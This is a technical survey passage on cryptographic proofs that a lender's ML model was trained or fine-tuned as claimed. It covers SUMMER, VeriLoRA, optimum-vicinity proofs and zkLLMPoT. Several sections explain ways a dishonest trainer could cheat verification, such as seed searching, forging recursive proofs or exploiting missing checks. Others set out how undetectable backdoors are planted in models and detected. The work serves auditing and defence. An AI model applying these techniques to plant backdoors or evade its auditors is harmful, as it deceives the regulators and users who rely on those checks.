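ResNet18, an image-recognition network, took about 258 seconds per batch. Weight updates took more than half of that time, which supports the suspicion in the previous section that timing only the gradients leaves out a good deal. Joining the 20 proofs produced a final proof about as large as the proof for a single batch.

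Abdolmaleki and colleagues mention both a 255-bit field and a 61-bit field for their experiments, and concede that the smaller one may not be secure enough for every use. In a 61-bit field, a false claim has about a one in $10^{18}$ chance of passing one random check, and a lender making the proof alone could make that many attempts on a large computing cluster. The protocol also lists the previous weights among its public inputs, so a lender that wanted to keep its model secret would have to replace them with a commitment.

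### SUMMER

Li and Fan (2025), in *SUMMER*, prove the training of recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. Such a network carries a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each item to the next. In simplified form, with a single weight $w$, inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, and no activation function, the first two states are

$$h_1 = wh_0 + x_1, \qquad h_2 = wh_1 + x_2$$

Computing $h_2$ uses the weight $w$ twice, so the gradient has two parts. If $w = 0.5$, $h_0 = x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, then $h_1$ is 1.5. A small increase in $w$ raises $h_2$ directly, at a rate of 1.5, and also through $h_1$, at a rate of 0.5 × 1, so the full gradient is 2. A lender that left out the second part would get 1.5, and over a long sequence it could leave out many such parts. The proof has to show that the network used the same weights at every position and added up every contribution.

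SUMMER uses sumcheck for this calculation. For softmax and tanh, the usual activation function in recurrent networks, it uses LogUp, the lookup argument built on sums of fractions that the first section described. Li and Fan say theirs is the first proof of training for recurrent networks to cover the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight update.

SUMMER also joins the steps differently from Kaizen. In Kaizen, each proof incorporates the one before it and merges polynomial commitments along the way. SUMMER gathers the commitments and proofs from the individual steps into Merkle trees, and ends with one commitment and one short proof. Li and Fan also compose the sumcheck and lookup proofs recursively, because a Merkle root alone would fix the list of step proofs without showing that any of them was valid, and the regulator would have to open and check them all.

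On a text model with 12 million parameters, proving took 70.1 seconds per step. The final proof was 165 kilobytes and took 20 milliseconds to check. Li and Fan report that proving was 8.5 times as fast as with an IVC baseline and used 11.6 times less memory. That speedup implies that the baseline took about ten minutes per step.

| | Kaizen | VeriDP | SUMMER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | VGG-11 | ResNet18 | Character-level recurrent network |
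| Parameters | 10 million | 11.2 million | 12 million |
| Proving time per step | 22 min | 4.3 min | 1.2 min |
| Final proof | 1.36 MB | 4.08 KB | 165 KB |
| Verification | 103 ms | 5 ms | 20 ms |

The tests differ too much to show that SUMMER is 19 times as good as Kaizen. The three networks have similar numbers of parameters but do very different amounts of arithmetic, and the tests used different batches and machines. The three results do show that a regulator can check a run of any length in about a tenth of a second or less. Even at SUMMER's 70 seconds per step, the lender would need eight days to prove 10,000 steps.

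### Soundness over thousands of steps

Knowledge soundness depends on an extractor, and recursion makes extraction much longer. The extractor first recovers the last step and the proof for the step before it. It then repeats the process on that earlier proof, and so on back to the first step.

In Nova, undoing a single fold takes three accepted runs with different values of $r$. If each level triples the work, going back 20 steps takes about 3.5 billion runs, and going back 10,000 steps is infeasible. The formal guarantee therefore covers only a fixed number of steps. According to Kothapalli and colleagues, all known general methods of recursion have this limit unless they make stronger assumptions about the extractor. They add that there are "no known attacks on arbitrary depth recursion".

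This looks more like a gap in the mathematics than a danger to the regulator, because nothing suggests that a lender could exploit it. Designers can narrow the gap by joining proofs in a tree. Merging 10,000 proofs in pairs takes only 14 levels, and by the same rough count the extractor would need fewer than five million runs. But a tree requires the lender either to record all the intermediate weights first or to prove the steps in small groups as it trains.

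### Hashing in place of the verifier's randomness

The regulator can't easily supply the random number $r$ at each step, because the constraints for the next step must recompute it. Recursive systems instead generate $r$ with the Fiat–Shamir transform.

Security proofs for this transform usually treat the hash function as a random oracle, an idealized function that gives a fresh random output for every new input. No one can write a random oracle as constraints, so a recursive proof must contain the code of a particular hash function, and the security proof then no longer applies. Kothapalli and colleagues state that they can argue for the security of this step only heuristically, and that other IVC schemes have the same problem.

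Cryptographers have long known of artificial protocols that are secure with truly random challenges but insecure with any real hash function. In 2025, researchers showed that even a fairly standard GKR-style system could accept a false statement if the prover was allowed to choose a specially constructed program. A recursive training proof uses similar components, and its constraints have to compute the hash function. An obvious precaution is for the regulator, or a public standard, to fix the constraints for the training algorithm, so that the lender cannot choose the program.

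Ordinary mistakes may be a greater risk. An early implementation of Nova, which ran on two linked elliptic curves, had a flaw that let a prover get false claims accepted. Its developers fixed the flaw after other cryptographers reported it. Recursion makes such flaws more serious. A lender that forges one of many separate step proofs still has to prove the other steps, but with a recursive proof it may be able to forge the proof for step 9,999, attach any weights it likes, and honestly prove only the last step.

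Folding also depends on commitments that can be added together, and most implementations use elliptic curves of about 256 bits, the size that the NSA's advisory of December 2026 put in doubt. Hash-based commitments avoid that risk but can't be added, so using them requires joining the steps by full recursion or by an accumulation method made for hashes. Cryptographers have also proposed folding schemes based on lattices, whose commitments can be added only while the committed numbers stay small.

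## Proving only the fine-tuning stage

Most organizations that use large language models take a base model that someone else trained and fine-tune it, which means they continue training it on a smaller dataset of their own. For example, the lender might fine-tune an open model with 7 billion parameters to read loan applications. It could then prove only that the fine-tuning steps turned a known base model into the committed one, without proving how the base model was trained.

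At present speeds, the developer of a large model has little choice but to prove only the fine-tuning stage. Xia and colleagues took 327 seconds to prove one fine-tuning step for a 13-billion-parameter model on 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). At that rate, proving the original training on a trillion tokens would take one graphics processor about 5,000 years. Fine-tuning may need only a few thousand steps, and it can leave almost all of the weights unchanged.

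The narrower claim also suits a customer who pays someone else to do the fine-tuning. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists ways the provider could cheat, such as skipping updates, shrinking the batches or substituting a cheaper base model.

### LoRA

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model by adding a small trained correction to some of its weight matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

The matrix $W$ comes from the base model and stays frozen. Training changes only $B$ and $A$. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8, $B$ is 4,096 by 8 and $A$ is 8 by 4,096, so together they have 65,536 weights, 1/256 as many as $W$.

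Liao and colleagues' VeriLoRA system adapts only the value matrix in each layer's attention mechanism, which combines information from different positions in the text. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 has 32 layers, so at rank 8 the lender would train about 2.1 million weights, or 0.03% of the model.

LoRA users normally set $B$ to zero at the start, so that training begins from exactly the base model. A proof should enforce this, or the lender could hide a ready-made change in the starting matrices. Liao and colleagues describe both matrices as randomly initialized. If they are, the regulator would also need proof that they came from an agreed seed.

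### The gradients of A and B

Let $X$ be the input to the adapted matrix, with one row per token, and let $V = XW'$ be its output. The backward pass supplies $G$, the gradient of the loss with respect to $V$. The gradient for the whole matrix would be $M = X^{\top}G$, as for any other layer. Each entry of $W'$ depends on $B$ and $A$ through

$$W'_{ij} = W_{ij} + \sum_k B_{ik}A_{kj}$$

so the chain rule gives

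$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B_{ik}} = \sum_j M_{ij}A_{kj}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial A_{kj}} = \sum_i B_{ik}M_{ij}$$

or, in matrix form, $\nabla B = MA^{\top}$ and $\nabla A = B^{\top}M$.

Take a 2 × 2 matrix at rank 1, with a single token $X = (1, 2)$ and $G = (0.5, -1)$. If $B$ is the column (1, 0) and $A$ is the row (1, 3), then

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -1 \\ 1 & -2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \nabla B = \begin{pmatrix} -2.5 \\ -5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \nabla A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

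The prover can get the same gradients without computing $M$, by multiplying in a different order:

$$\nabla B = X^{\top}(GA^{\top}), \qquad \nabla A = (XB)^{\top}G$$

For 2,048 tokens at rank 8, $GA^{\top}$ and $XB$ together have 32,768 entries, while $M$ has 16.8 million, so this order leaves far fewer intermediate values to round and commit to. VeriLoRA's published equations compute $M$ first. They also give $\nabla A$ as $MB^{\top}$, which is presumably a misprint, since the dimensions don't match.

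### Why the frozen layers stay in the proof

If a lender could supply any $G$, it could push $A$ and $B$ in almost any direction. To show that $G$ is correct, the lender has to prove the forward pass through every layer up to the loss and the backward pass down to the adapted matrix. Both passes multiply by the frozen weights.

Training needs three matrix products for each weight matrix, and freezing the matrix removes only the one that computes the gradient of its weights. LoRA therefore cuts the number of trained weights more than 3,000-fold in the example above, but it cuts the matrix arithmetic by only about a third.

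The larger savings come from handling the weights. The lender can commit to the frozen weights once and reuse the commitment at every step. Proving the updates also takes little time, less than 0.2 seconds per step in VeriLoRA, whereas it took up more than half of the proving time in VeriDP's test on ResNet18. Storing every intermediate version of 2.1 million weights over 10,000 steps takes about 84 gigabytes at four bytes per weight, compared with 280 terabytes for all 7 billion.

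### How VeriLoRA proves a step

VeriLoRA uses sumcheck for the matrix products and lookups for softmax and SwiGLU, the activation function in LLaMA models. The backward pass needs another lookup table for SwiGLU's derivative. An earlier version of VeriLoRA was called *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The similarly named *ZKLoRA* (2025) is a different system. It proves that a private LoRA module fits its base model when making predictions, and does not cover training.

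Softmax turns a row of scores $z_i$ into positive weights that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} = e^{z_i - s}, \qquad s = \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The prover subtracts the shift $s$ and splits the resulting exponent into digits. In base 10, for instance, $e^{-37} = e^{-30} \times e^{-7}$, so two tables of 10 rows can replace one of 100. VeriLoRA uses five digits, each with a table of 65,536 rows.

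The commitments use BLS12-381, an elliptic curve designed for pairings, so the doubts that the NSA's advisory raised apply here too.

The published protocol also seems to lack some necessary checks:

- **The softmax shift.** The protocol checks the digits, the exponentials and their product, but not that each row adds up to 1. A lender could raise $s$ by ln 2 and halve every weight in the row.
- **Normalization.** LLaMA models rescale each token's numbers before each main block of a layer. The equations that the protocol sets out to prove skip this calculation, and it has no lookup for the reciprocal square root involved.
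- **The direct path through a layer.** Each layer adds its input to its result, as in $x + f(x)$. If $f$ has a slope of 0.1, the sum has a slope of 1.1, but the printed gradient formula includes only the 0.1.

The released code may handle all of these correctly. The regulator would have to read it to find out.

### What one step costs

Liao and colleagues tested six models on one 80 GB A100 GPU, using a batch of one text. Proving a step took from 122 seconds for the smallest model to 249 seconds for OPT 13B.

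| Model | Making the commitments | Size of the commitments | Checking the proof | Total memory allocated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 156 s | 136 MB | 1.87 s | 2.6 TB |
| OPT 6.7B | 285 s | 165 MB | 1.95 s | 3.1 TB |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 232 s | 183 MB | 2.23 s | 2.9 TB |
| LLaMA-3.2 11B | 299 s | 228 MB | 2.99 s | 3.9 TB |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 304 s | 225 MB | 3.49 s | 3.9 TB |
| OPT 13B | 554 s | 233 MB | 3.73 s | 3.9 TB |

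The memory figures are totals of all memory the prover allocated over the step, and peak use stayed below 80 gigabytes. Liao and colleagues do not report the length of the text, the LoRA rank or the total size of the proof. They describe proving as about three orders of magnitude slower than ordinary fine-tuning, but their times for the 3-billion-parameter model, 121.93 seconds for proving and 0.89 seconds for fine-tuning, differ by a factor of about 137.

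The two versions of the work also differ on what the commitments contain. In the later version, they cover the model's weights, so they would need to be made only once. In the earlier version, *zkLoRA*, they cover the intermediate values, which change at every step. For the smallest model, proving 1,000 steps would take about 34 hours if the commitments cover the weights and 77 if they cover the intermediate values. The later account is more plausible, because Xia and colleagues treat the weight commitment as a one-time step in their own measurements of the same code.

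Those measurements, by a team that includes one of VeriLoRA's designers, also show how proving time depends on text length. The total for the 13-billion-parameter model at 2,048 tokens was measured directly, and the other totals are calculated from the share of proving time spent on openings.

| | 7B, 64 tokens | 7B, 2,048 tokens | 13B, 64 tokens | 13B, 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the frozen weights | 11.5 s | 11.5 s | 12.4 s | 12.4 s |
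| Opening intermediate values | 6.2 s | 54.6 s | 6.7 s | 67.7 s |
| Whole proof | 38 s | 253 s | 45 s | 327 s |

Even with a reusable commitment, the prover has to open the frozen weights at new random points in every step. This takes the same time however much text the step contains, so long texts take much less time per token to prove. For the smaller model, 32 times as many tokens take less than seven times as long. Larger batches should reduce the time per token similarly, as long as they fit in memory. A step with 2,048 tokens on the 13-billion-parameter model already needed at least 45 gigabytes.

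Checking was much slower than in the original tests. Xia and colleagues found that it took 14% to 31% of the proving time, compared with about 1.5% in the figures from Liao and colleagues. Xia and colleagues also list a separate claim of 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step for LoRA fine-tuning, but give no model size, so it can't be compared fairly with VeriLoRA.

### From one step to a whole run

VeriLoRA produces a set of proofs for each step and does not join them. For the lender's 7-billion-parameter model, 10,000 steps of one 2,048-token text each would take about 29 days to prove on one processor. The lender could divide the work among 30 processors and finish in a day, since it can store $A$ and $B$ after every step.

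The regulator would have a harder time, because checking all the proofs would take between four and nine days if verification takes 14% to 31% as long as proving. The fine-tuning itself would take about three hours at the speed Liao and colleagues measured. Recursion could reduce the regulator's work to one short check, but a verifier that runs for several seconds or more would add a lot to the proof of every step.

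VeriLoRA's protocol also samples a batch at each step without proving that the sampling was honest.

Another gap is that VeriLoRA proves plain gradient descent, whereas LoRA users commonly train with AdamW. *ReplayAudit*, by Xia and colleagues, lists what each step must then pass to the next: the LoRA weights, AdamW's two running averages, the state of the random number generator, the learning-rate schedule, the step counters and the position in the data. AdamW should add little to the proof because LoRA trains so few weights. At about five rounding or range checks per weight, it would need around 10 million checks per step. By comparison, a 2,048-token forward pass through 32 layers produces 134 million attention scores even with only one attention head per layer, and each score needs several lookups.

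### Binding the base model

A proof of fine-tuning does not cover how the base model was trained. The model's developer might have used stolen data or planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. The lender could also train a model on forbidden data and present it as the base model. The regulator therefore needs to know which base model the lender committed to.

For a public model, it can download the weights and recompute the commitment. Based on the table above, this would take about four minutes for LLaMA-2 7B on an A100. The lender would have to reveal any random string it used in the commitment, which is harmless when the weights are public. Both parties must also use the same rule to convert the weights to fixed-point numbers, because different rounding would give a different commitment.

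If the base model's weights are private, its developer can sign a commitment to them. Each company that fine-tunes the model then proves that it started from the committed weights. *ReplayAudit* puts such a commitment into a signed specification, along with the model's name and version and the LoRA and other training settings. The provider and customer agree on the specification before training, and the record of each training step includes the specification's fingerprint.

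The developer should sign a commitment that the proof system can use directly. If the developer instead signed a SHA-256 hash of the model file, the lender would have to prove that its committed weights match the file. A 7-billion-parameter model at two bytes per weight fills 14 gigabytes. SHA-256 processes 64 bytes at a time, and each 64-byte block takes more than 20,000 constraints, so hashing the file inside the proof would take over four trillion constraints.

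### Proving only the shape of the change

A still narrower claim leaves out the fine-tuning steps as well. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks*, prove that a model differs from a committed base model only by a change of a permitted kind, such as one of low rank. Their method treats the entries of the change as coefficients of a polynomial $P(x, y)$. If the change has rank $r$ or less, the polynomial splits into $r$ products,

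$$P(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{r} f_k(x)\,g_k(y)$$

and the prover commits to all the parts before the verifier checks the equation at a random point. In the 2 × 2 example, $BA$ has the entries 1 and 3 in its top row and zeros below, so $P = 1 + 3y$, which is a single product with $f = 1$.

The proof doesn't depend on the number of training steps, but it doesn't show that any training took place, since the lender could have written $B$ and $A$ by hand. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that a permitted change can still be harmful and recommend separate safety tests.

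They also describe a test for changes that are small overall, which multiplies the change by random lists of 1s and −1s and checks that every total stays below a threshold. This test accepts larger changes than they claim. For a size limit of 1 and an error rate of 1%, their formulas give 19 totals, a threshold of 4.06, and a maximum size of 1.34 for an accepted change. But if the lender changes a single weight by 4, every total is 4 or −4, so the change always passes.

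## Proving the result instead of the run

A full-run proof shows that the lender followed its training algorithm. Tan and colleagues argue that this is the wrong thing to prove, because a lender can follow the algorithm and still steer the model by trying many random seeds. They propose instead to prove that the finished model is close to the best possible one for the committed data, however the lender arrived at it.

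### What a choice of seed can change

To measure the problem, Tan and colleagues trained logistic regression models on five datasets. For each dataset they trained a reference model, then 1,000 more models that differed only in their seeds. They called a prediction confident if the reference model gave a probability below 0.45 or above 0.55, and borderline otherwise. They counted a prediction as flipped if at least one of the 1,000 seeds moved it to the other side of 0.5.

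| Dataset | Records | Confident predictions flipped | Borderline predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 30,162 | 3.7% | 43.5% |
| Bank | 45,211 | 3.3% | 45.5% |
| Heart | 246,013 | 1.5% | 48.9% |
| Chess1 | 524,287 | 13.5% | 44.6% |
| Chess2 | 1,048,575 | 13.4% | 44.6% |

These percentages show the share of people a lender could target one at a time. A lender that wants to refuse a particular applicant can search for a seed that produces a refusal, but it must then accept that seed's predictions for everyone else. Any single seed probably flips a far smaller share of predictions than the percentages in the table.

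The results are also hard to reconcile with another measurement in the same work. Regularized logistic regression has a single best model, so runs that get close enough to it give nearly the same predictions whatever the seed. Tan and colleagues report that 1,000 models trained on Adult for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data) all ended within 0.00001 of the optimum. Models that close together could not disagree about a confident prediction for any ordinary record. The runs in the seed experiment must have stopped much further from the optimum, and Tan and colleagues do not explain why. For this kind of model, a lender gains little from choosing a seed if the regulator can ensure that training converged.

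### Bounding the distance from the optimum

The proof relies on regularization, a common technique that adds a penalty for large weights to the loss. The penalty is $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$, where $\|w\|$ is the Euclidean norm of the weight vector and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength.

A loss is $m$-strongly convex if it curves upwards at least as sharply as the parabola $\frac{m}{2}x^2$ in every direction. For any two lists of weights $w$ and $v$,

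$$L(v) \ge L(w) + \nabla L(w)\cdot(v-w) + \tfrac{m}{2}\|v-w\|^2$$

The same inequality holds with $w$ and $v$ swapped. Adding the two versions gives

$$(\nabla L(w) - \nabla L(v))\cdot(w-v) \ge m\,\|w-v\|^2$$

Now let $v$ be the optimal weights $w^*$, where the gradient is zero. The left side is then at most $\|\nabla L(w)\|$ times $\|w-w^*\|$, and dividing both sides by $\|w-w^*\|$ leaves

$$\|w-w^*\| \le \frac{\|\nabla L(w)\|}{m} \le \frac{\|\nabla L(w)\|}{\lambda}$$

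The last step works because the logistic loss is convex and the penalty adds curvature of exactly $\lambda$, so $m$ is at least $\lambda$. The lender can therefore bound its model's distance from the optimum without knowing where the optimum is.

For a single weight with the loss $\frac{1}{2}(w-3)^2 + \frac{1}{2}w^2$, where the second term is the penalty and $\lambda = 1$, the gradient is $2w - 3$, so the optimum is 1.5. At $w = 1.6$ the gradient is 0.2, and the formula gives a maximum distance to the optimum of 0.2. This is twice the true distance of 0.1 because the formula ignores the curvature of the first term.

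Tan and colleagues call a model $\varepsilon$-vicinal if it is within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. For logistic regression, such a model's predicted probability differs from the optimal model's by at most $0.25\,\|x\|\,\varepsilon$, where $\|x\|$ is the norm of the borrower's feature vector. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and $\|x\|$ is 8, the difference is at most 0.02.

The lender commits to its data and weights and proves the length of one gradient, computed over the whole dataset. The proof doesn't use the random seed, and the work needed to produce it doesn't depend on the number of training steps.

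A lender could still adjust the weights by hand within the permitted distance. Tan and colleagues tested 1,000 random models within 0.01 of the optimum on each dataset, and none flipped a confident prediction. But random changes are a weak test, because a cheating lender would move the weights in the direction that most affects its target. The formula covers that case, and at a distance of 0.01 it bounds the change in the prediction below 0.05 for most records, but not all. Borderline applicants have less protection. Random models within 0.01 flipped 10% to 16% of borderline predictions, and models within 0.1 flipped 89% or more, about twice as many as the choice of seed did.

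The regulator should also fix $\lambda$ in advance. Each value of $\lambda$ has its own optimum, so a lender free to choose $\lambda$ could search through its values instead of seeds.

### Keeping rounding errors on the safe side

In this proof, a rounding error can make a false statement look true. Suppose the gradient is 0.001, $\lambda$ is 0.01, and the proof uses units of 1/256. The gradient rounds to zero, so the proof would show that the model is exactly at the optimum, even though the formula allows a distance of up to 0.1.

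Tan and colleagues prevent this with interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit. In units of 1/256, 0.1 lies between 25 and 26. To multiply 0.1 by itself, the prover computes 25 × 25 = 625 and 26 × 26 = 676, divides both by 256, and rounds the lower result down to 2 and the upper result up to 3. The true answer, 0.01, lies between 2/256 and 3/256. If any of the numbers could be negative, the prover computes all four products of the limits and keeps the smallest and largest. It uses the upper limit of the final distance, so rounding can only make the model look worse than it is.

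The sigmoid, the smooth curve that turns a score into a probability, needs separate treatment. Garg and colleagues approximate it with three straight segments, which give 1 at a score of 0.5, where the sigmoid is about 0.62. Applying such an approximation to both limits would produce an interval that misses the true value. Tan and colleagues instead use two functions made of straight segments, one always below the sigmoid and one always above it.

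For positive scores the sigmoid bends downwards, so a line joining two points on the curve lies below it between those points, and a tangent lies above it. At a score of 1.5, for example, the line joining the points at 0 and 2 gives 0.786, the sigmoid gives 0.818, and the tangent at 1 gives 0.829. For negative scores the curve bends upwards, so the tangent provides the lower limit and the joining line the upper one. Their written instructions use tangents for both limits at negative scores and joining lines for both at positive scores, which would be unsound. This is probably a misprint, because the errors they measured all fall on the correct side.

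### Tests on five datasets

Tan and colleagues tested the method on logistic regression and on support vector machines, which separate two groups of data points with the widest possible margin. They ran the prover and the verifier on separate 16-core machines.

| Dataset | Proved distance, logistic regression | Proved distance, support vector machine | Time, logistic regression | Data sent, logistic regression |
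|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.0073 | 0.014 | 13 min | 4 GB |
| Bank | 0.0084 | 0.018 | 23 min | 12 GB |
| Heart | 0.0081 | 0.061 | 4.9 h | 106 GB |
| Chess1 | 0.0077 | 0.0072 | 1.7 h | 139 GB |
| Chess2 | 0.0080 | 0.0082 | 3.4 h | 203 GB |

Rounding accounts for nearly all of the proved distance from the optimum for logistic regression on Adult. In a separate test, interval arithmetic and the bounds on the sigmoid added between 0.0066 and 0.0082 to that distance, while the models themselves were within 0.00001 of the optimum. Dividing the sigmoid into more than the 20 pieces used here would tighten the result, and Tan and colleagues expect this to add little work.

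For logistic regression, the proof's Boolean circuit, which works on individual bits, was up to 246 times smaller than the one needed to prove all 1,000 epochs of training. The arithmetic circuit, which works on whole field elements, was up to 4.6 times smaller. For support vector machines, the Boolean circuit was up to 370 times smaller and the arithmetic circuit up to 16 times smaller.

These ratios depend on the length of the run. Checking the distance for logistic regression takes about as many Boolean gates as proving four epochs, but as many multiplications as proving 220 to 270 epochs. In a proof system based on multiplications, proving a whole run of 100 epochs would therefore take less work than checking the distance. Tan and colleagues also estimate that the protocol of Garg and colleagues would need about 145 hours for 1,000 epochs on a dataset similar to Heart, roughly 30 times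 as long as their own method. They call this comparison rough because the two systems use different kinds of proof.

The theorem for support vector machines covers the weights but not the intercept, a constant added to every score. Unless the proof also checks or regularizes the intercept, a lender could refuse more applicants by setting it by hand and fitting the best weights around it.

### Why the method does not reach deep networks

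A neural network's gradient can be zero even when its weights are not optimal. In the two-layer network used earlier to explain backpropagation, setting every weight to zero makes every gradient zero, so a network that has learned nothing would pass the test.

Tan and colleagues point to research that rewrites the training of some neural networks as a convex problem. Pilanci and Ergen did this in 2020 for networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU units. Their convex version has a separate set of weights for every activation pattern, which is a way for a ReLU unit to be on for some training records and off for the rest. With 30,000 records and 23 features, there can be more than $10^{70}$ patterns. A lender could use a sample of the patterns, but it would then prove closeness to the optimum of a different problem.

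The convex version also has constraints on its weights, so the gradient need not be zero at the optimum. Its penalty is also not strongly convex. Adding the usual $\lambda$ term would restore strong convexity but change which model is best. At most, these reformulations could extend the method to very small, shallow networks. Tan and colleagues say the method cannot apply to the networks Kaizen handles.

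Four of the same researchers have since tried a different kind of result proof for deep networks. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2026) builds on the observation that models tend to work better on new data if small changes to their weights barely affect the loss. The prover takes a few extra training steps from the finished model, using random batches and pushing the weights towards higher loss before computing each update. The score is the variation in the model's sensitivity over these steps, and a low score suggests a stable model.

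Across 1,152 image models, this score tracked the gap between training and test loss better than earlier measures. It also flagged a model with a backdoor planted through 1% of its training images. That model was as accurate as a clean one, but its score was about 16 times as high.

Proving the score for VGG-11 would take an estimated 89 minutes, compared with 118,671 hours, or more than 13 years, to prove a training run of 150 epochs. Both figures are extrapolations from Kaizen's measurements. The proof certifies only the score, and the link between the score and performance on new data is empirical. The method also assumes that someone has authenticated the dataset. The random batches must stay unpredictable until the lender has committed to the model, or the lender could keep adjusting the model until it scored well on them.

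### zkLLMPoT

The system of Liang and colleagues, zkLLMPoT, applies result proofs to language models and uses no training data in the proof. It works in this order:

1. The auditor chooses a measure, such as the model's loss on a piece of text, and a range of acceptable values.
2. The developer commits to the model's weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test text and sends it to the developer.
4. The developer runs the committed model on the text and proves the resulting value.
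5. The auditor checks the proof and accepts if the value falls within the range.

The usual measure is based on the probability that the model gives to each actual next token. If it gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the total loss is

$$-\ln 0.5 - \ln 0.25 - \ln 0.8 \approx 2.30$$

Because the developer commits to the weights before seeing the text, it cannot train the model on the test.

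Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model, using 512 tokens of text. Checking the proof takes less than half a second. For the smaller models, the proof is 17 to 20 megabytes, and committing to the weights, which is done once per model, takes another 138 to 206 seconds.

However, these times are estimates rather than timings of complete proofs of real models, and they cover only the operations the prototype measures. Liang and colleagues timed each kind of operation separately on made-up numbers of the right dimensions, then added up the times according to each model's design. For some model sizes, they interpolated the times for nonlinear operations. Softmax accounts for 56% to 64% of the total time for the smaller models.

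A single 512-token text is also a short test. Liang and colleagues cite earlier research in which training on biomedical text lowered the average loss per token from 1.32 to 0.99. If the average loss varied between texts by about 0.5, testing on one text could not reliably detect that improvement. Using a hundred texts would reduce the uncertainty to about 0.05, but the proofs would take about 1.6 hours at 59 seconds each.

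Despite its name, zkLLMPoT proves nothing about the training data or the training steps. A lender could download someone else's model, commit to its weights and pass the test. Liang and colleagues warn against treating their proof as a guarantee of where a model came from. The proof also applies to a copy of the weights converted to integers, so the regulator would need further assurance that the lender's customers are using the same model.

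### The case for proving the run

Researchers who prove the training run reply that a good result does not show which data or procedure produced it. According to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, a proof of the training steps fails if the developer swaps in a forbidden sample, skips or reorders updates, or changes the settings. A test of the finished model's loss would miss most of these changes.

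This objection is much stronger against zkLLMPoT than against optimum vicinity. Regularized logistic regression has only one optimum for a given dataset, so proving that a model is near it ties the model closely to that data. The training procedure can still matter, because a lender that adds noise to protect its customers' privacy deliberately moves the weights away from the optimum, and so might fail a strict distance check despite being honest.

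In *ZKPROV*, Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025) try to connect a language model to its dataset without proving the training steps. An authority signs a description of the dataset, and the developer commits to the change in the weights, $\Delta W$. The developer then derives a list of numbers $v$ from the random values in its commitments to the description and signature, and proves that it computed $\Delta W \cdot v$ correctly. But the developer can do this for any change in the weights. If $v$ is (3, 5), a change of (2, −1) gives 1 and a change of (4, 7) gives 47, and the developer can prove either result. None of the equations involves the dataset's records or a gradient, so the developer could train on other data and attach the signed description afterwards.

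Hidden backdoors provide evidence for both sides. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, describe two ways for a dishonest trainer to plant one:

- **Changing the finished model.** The trainer adds a mechanism based on digital signatures to a finished classifier. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly find a single input on which the altered and original models differ. Testing the model's results would not reveal the change, but a proof of the run would fail because the training algorithm did not produce the altered model.
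- **Choosing the random numbers.** For certain models with a random first layer, the trainer follows the algorithm faithfully on the agreed data but draws its random numbers from a specially structured distribution. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can detect the backdoor, even with full access to the weights and data. An ordinary proof of the run would pass.

The second attack supports the view that a correct run is not enough, but proving the result would not stop it either. A model of this kind usually has a convex final stage, and a lender could truthfully prove that this stage is near its optimum even though the random layer beneath it contains the backdoor. The remedies Goldwasser and colleagues suggest, such as having the verifier supply the randomness, all strengthen a proof of the run.

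Deriving every random number from one short seed should block this attack even if the lender picks the seed, since practically no seed would produce the hidden structure. The seed has to come from the verifier or a public source to rule out seed searching as well. In *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024), for example, the seed comes from the previous block of a blockchain, so nobody can predict it. A trainer that already has a finished model must train again with the new seed, so the lender would have to pay for that second run as well as for proving every step.

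Seed searching takes the least compute for small models such as logistic regression, which are also the models optimum vicinity works for. For these models, proving the result is the better choice if the regulator mainly cares that the model fits the committed data. For deep networks, the existing result proofs establish narrower facts, such as how well a model predicts a given text, and cannot replace a proof of the run when the regulator needs to know which data the run used.

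A developer can also combine proofs of the run and the result. Allen and colleagues describe ZKAudit, in which the developer first proves that its committed model came from training on its committed data. Auditors can later ask for proofs of other calculations on the same data and weights. Liang and colleagues cite a proving time of 328 seconds per training step for ZKAudit on an image network with 3.5 million parameters. At that rate, the initial proof for a run of 10,000 steps would take about 38 days.

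## Proving that training obeyed a privacy or fairness rule

Differential privacy, a rule about how to train, limits how much a model can reveal about any one person in its training data. It makes training random enough that a single record hardly affects the resulting model. According to *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026), Google used it to train the language model VaultGemma, and Meta publishes software for it.

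A training algorithm $A$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D') \in S] + \delta$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.55 and $\delta$ is tiny, changing one customer's record can make any outcome at most about 1.73 times as likely.

This definition compares probabilities over all the models that training could have produced, and the finished weights are only one of those models. A lender that left out the randomness could end up with weights that a properly random run might also have produced, so inspecting the weights cannot establish that the lender followed the rule.

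An auditor can attack the model to see how much it leaks, but a better attack might always reveal more. *Confidential-DPproof* (Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues, 2024) cites a case in which attacks showed that $\varepsilon$ was at least 1.6, while the calculated upper limit was 8. An auditor with only the attack result could not have distinguished a correct claim that $\varepsilon$ was at most 8 from a false claim that it was at most 2.

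### Clipping and noise

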